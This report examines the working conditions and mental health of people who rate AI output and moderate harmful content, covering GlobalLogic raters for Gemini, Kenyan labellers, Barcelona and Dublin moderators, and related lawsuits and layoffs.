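Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a Guardian article by Varsha Bansal about GlobalLogic, a firm whose staff rate the output of Gemini and of Google's AI search summaries. Rachael Sawyer, one of ten current and former workers Bansal interviewed, joined in March 2024 as a "writing analyst". At first she mostly checked summaries of meetings and chats, and only occasionally flagged violent or sexual material that Gemini had produced. Later she only flagged such material. She had to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, and began to have panic attacks. She said nobody had warned her about the content or asked her to sign a consent form, and her employer gave her no mental health support.

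Sawyer's exposure became more concentrated, but automation may not have been the reason. A model could have taken over the meeting summaries and left her with the extreme material, or GlobalLogic could have wanted a few people to specialise in it.

Another rater described a job much like the one Constitutional AI gave to a model in 2022. She read a prompt and two answers, then chose the one that better fitted the guidelines. Some prompts were what she called "sensitivity tasks", such as a question about the benefits of conscripting child soldiers. Google researchers had found in 2023 that a model could make harmlessness comparisons cheaply and well, but people were still making them for Google in 2025.

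Google said that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its algorithms or models. If that is right, these raters were testing finished systems, so automating the training labels would not have spared them. GlobalLogic had 25 specialist raters in 2023 and later almost 2,000. Layoffs in 2025 left roughly 1,500 raters of all kinds. Most of what they read was presumably harmless, but even with AI feedback, Google needed many more people to read what its models wrote.

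Sawyer also said that the rules were loosened in 2025 so that Gemini could repeat a racial slur or pornographic text if the user had written it first, but not introduce such material itself. Google denied that its policy on hate speech had changed. Fewer answers count as harmful under such a rule, but a rater still has to read the material to decide who introduced it.

Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers a wider group of Americans. The union's branch for workers at Google's parent company and TechEquity, a campaign group, surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer, and the researchers describe access to mental health benefits as limited or absent. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, so most could not easily have paid for a therapist. The survey is small,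 includes many kinds of data workers and was run by organisations that campaign on the subject, so it is better evidence that raters would struggle to get treatment than of how many need it.

### Pornography, crime scenes and companion chatbots

Much of the worst recent exposure in Kenya involves images and video. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day annotating what happened in every frame of pornographic videos for a data labelling company. He then started a second job as the person behind AI sex chatbots, messaging people he suspected were in the United States. An algorithm determined which persona he adopted. After months of this he had insomnia and PTSD and could not respond to his wife.

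In the second job, a person did work that customers thought a machine was doing. Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which workers investigate their own workplaces, published Asia's account as *The Labor Behind AI Intimacy*. It describes how the emotions of people like Asia become data. If companies train companion chatbots on conversations from this job, the chatbots may eventually spare others from doing it, but only after people have done it first.

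Ephantus Kanyugi, another Kenyan labeller, worked on photographs of crime scenes. He told the news agency AFP that labellers had to zoom in on dead people's wounds and outline them, without any mental health support. According to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), which carries the AFP story, the purpose of such work is to teach a model to write autopsy reports. This makes the model more useful rather than safer, so having a model judge harmlessness would not have helped Kanyugi. Asia's videos are harder to classify, because a company could use frame-by-frame labels to train either a filter that blocks pornography or a generator that makes it, and it is unclear from Asia's account which they were for.

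Sama's Kenyan staff saw upsetting footage for a third purpose, annotating video from Meta's smart glasses. They told Swedish journalists that the video showed people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Meta then ended the contract, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*, and the Sama workers who lost their jobs as a result had six days' notice. British and Kenyan regulators began investigations. Those workers no longer watch the footage, but there is no evidence that a model replaced them. In TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, Sama said it would keep annotating data and evaluating models, but it later decided to liquidate.

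Companies have stopped using Kenyan workers before, without any sign that the work had ended. In March 2024, Remotasks, a subsidiary of Scale AI, closed thousands of accounts belonging to workers in African countries. AFP also found that developers increasingly want specialists, and another Scale subsidiary advertises $30 to $50 an hour for people who know biology or can code in Spanish. A biologist who tests whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison will earn more than a worker who sorts descriptions of rape, and may find the work less distressing.

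### Moderators who trained their replacements

In the union survey, 52% of the Americans believed they were training AI to replace other workers, and 36% believed they were training it to replace themselves. Social media moderators in Barcelona have made a similar complaint. El Salto's *Moderadores de Facebook y TikTok* (2026) presents their mental health as a sacrifice made to train AI. Their employer had assured them they were tracking fake news, but they spent years secretly watching the worst material on the platforms. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) adds that nobody told them what the work was for.

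Companies train automatic filters on moderators' decisions, so these moderators probably helped to build such filters. It is harder to show that the filters replaced them. Meta ended the contract for their work in 2025, and lawyers for Meta and the outsourcing firm Telus told a court that the layoffs had economic causes. The union FIST rejects this, saying that the layoffs were retaliation and that more than half of the dismissed workers had started legal action over unequal pay. The union also pointed out that Telus still offers services elsewhere in Europe, The Straits Times reports. If some of the moderation moved there, other people are now viewing the harmful material.

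Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that TikTok planned to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its staff there, while platforms invested in AI and moved part of the work to cheaper countries. RMIT puts the number of TikTok jobs at 300. A union's open letter lists specialists in child abuse, violent extremism and self-harm among those at risk. These specialists would handle the hardest cases that an automatic system passed on. Without them, TikTok would have to give those cases to someone else or let the system decide.

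The same material can do more harm when the work of viewing it moves to an outsourcing firm in a poorer country, where moderators may be less able to get help. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found that moderators employed directly by companies in Britain and the United States generally have good mental health support whenever they need it. But TikTok moderators at Telus in Turkey had to use their breaks to see a psychologist, and several at another contractor in Colombia called their support inadequate.

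### Whether people should do the work at all

Some people think the best way to protect raters is to eliminate the job. Jelani, the former Meta moderator in the African study, took this view of the worst cases, and RMIT welcomes the possibility that better AI could leave fewer workers traumatised. The case for this is strong where the material is extreme, because higher wages compensate raters for the harm but don't prevent it, and counselling has a mixed record.

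Workers' groups mostly ask for better pay and conditions. Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi group that had about 800 members in October 2025. The association wants higher pay, mental health care, better benefits and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements, and it planned a code of conduct for the large labelling platforms. In America, the union calls on AI companies to let data workers organise and bargain without fear of breaking non-disclosure agreements. UNI Global Union made the same demand at Covalen. Its general secretary, Christy Hoffman, argued in The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026) that outsourcing pushes responsibility down the supply chain and leaves workers to suffer the consequences.

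Their main objection to automation is that it can end the job without helping people the job has already hurt. The Sama workers who labelled text for OpenAI lost income when their exposure stopped, and hundreds of Covalen's workers faced losing their jobs. Covalen offered only the redundancy pay that Irish law requires, and about 400 of these workers would receive nothing because they had worked there for less than two years. Of those 400, 58 were only a few weeks short of two years.

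Meta treated its own staff much better. The 350 people it was laying off in Ireland could expect at least 16 weeks' pay, two more weeks for each year of service, and extended health insurance. Sixteen weeks' pay would be roughly €9,800 at the average salary of about €32,000 that Bohan gave for AI workers at outsourcing firms. The insurance may matter more than the money to someone who has spent months pretending to be suicidal, because the symptoms can continue after the contract ends.

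Meta's rules also made it harder to find another job. Someone who leaves one of its contractors has to wait six months before working on a Meta project for another contractor, and some Covalen workers said they had lost job offers as a result. Industry sources told The Irish Times that such policies are standard and that people remain free to work for other clients. Nobody defended the rule as a way to give distressed raters some rest, and it could do that only for those who could afford to stop working.

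Workers also dispute that companies can do without them. In *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe* (Burne, 2026), the former trainer says human reviewers remain essential as Meta uses AI to police more harmful material. Other workers in Ireland said that people who post images of child abuse are good at disguising them from automatic systems. Workers who want to keep their jobs have a reason to say this. But if they are right, abolishing the job would leave some of that material online, where children and other users might see it instead of paid reviewers seeing it.

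A company could adopt both remedies by giving the most extreme material to a model and paying to treat the people who had already read it. But raters can strike for compensation only while the company needs their labour, so those who wait until a model has replaced them have to rely on the courts or the company's goodwill.

### Lawsuits and changes to the rules

Workers have taken their complaints to court in several countries. *Arranca el juicio por el despido a moderadores de las redes* (Lourenço and Caña, 2026) reports that former moderators at Telus in Barcelona had made more than 1,200 complaints about post-traumatic stress or severe depression. About 700 may join a collective lawsuit, according to Barna News' *Court seeks Meta contract after Barcelona job cuts* (2026). The law firm preparing the lawsuit is also seeking between €200,000 and €500,000 for the family of Inés Mendoza, a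 former moderator who died by suicide in October.

| Dispute | What workers want or allege | Companies' position | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, United States | Unpaid wages, wrong employment status, disturbing chats without proper safeguards | Warns workers, lets them stop a task, offers a support line | In court in October 2025 |
| Telus and Meta, Barcelona, dismissals | Their jobs back | Layoffs were economic, and the two firms have a purely commercial relationship | Court waiting for Meta's contract in November 2026 |
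| Telus and Meta, Barcelona, injuries | Compensation for psychological harm | Meta has not been charged in a separate criminal case | Lawyers preparing claims in October 2026 |
| Covalen, Dublin | Better redundancy pay, union recognition | Prefers to deal with employees directly | Strikes in January and May 2026 |

The suits against Scale AI are the most relevant to language models. Plaintiffs said they had to talk to a chatbot about how to commit suicide, poison a person or murder someone. Scale AI replied that it always warns workers and lets them stop, which is the kind of consent Sawyer said she never had at GlobalLogic. The courts may have to decide whether a worker who earns very little per task is really free to stop.

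Catalonia's High Court paused its ruling on the dismissals to see the full contract between Meta and its subcontractor. Many employment cases about poor psychological care have focused on Meta's subcontractors rather than Meta, so evidence that Meta controlled the work could make it easier to hold a client responsible. The outcome could also affect raters, because AI developers hire them through the same kind of contract.

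Little of this has changed the law so far. AFP found in October 2025 that Kenya had no law on data annotation. In Ireland, the union asked for a review of the rules on collective redundancy and stronger protection for outsourced staff. The union complained in the Irish Examiner's *Laid off workers at Meta contractor Covalen to mount strike action* that the government had promised to support Meta's own employees but had not answered requests about Covalen's. The clearest agreement to improve care is a 2020 American settlement in which Meta agreed to provide counselling to social media moderators.

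Raters have since described several changes that made their jobs harder. Covalen cut wellness breaks, and one GlobalLogic rater's time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In December 2024, Google told contractors working on Gemini that they could no longer skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge.
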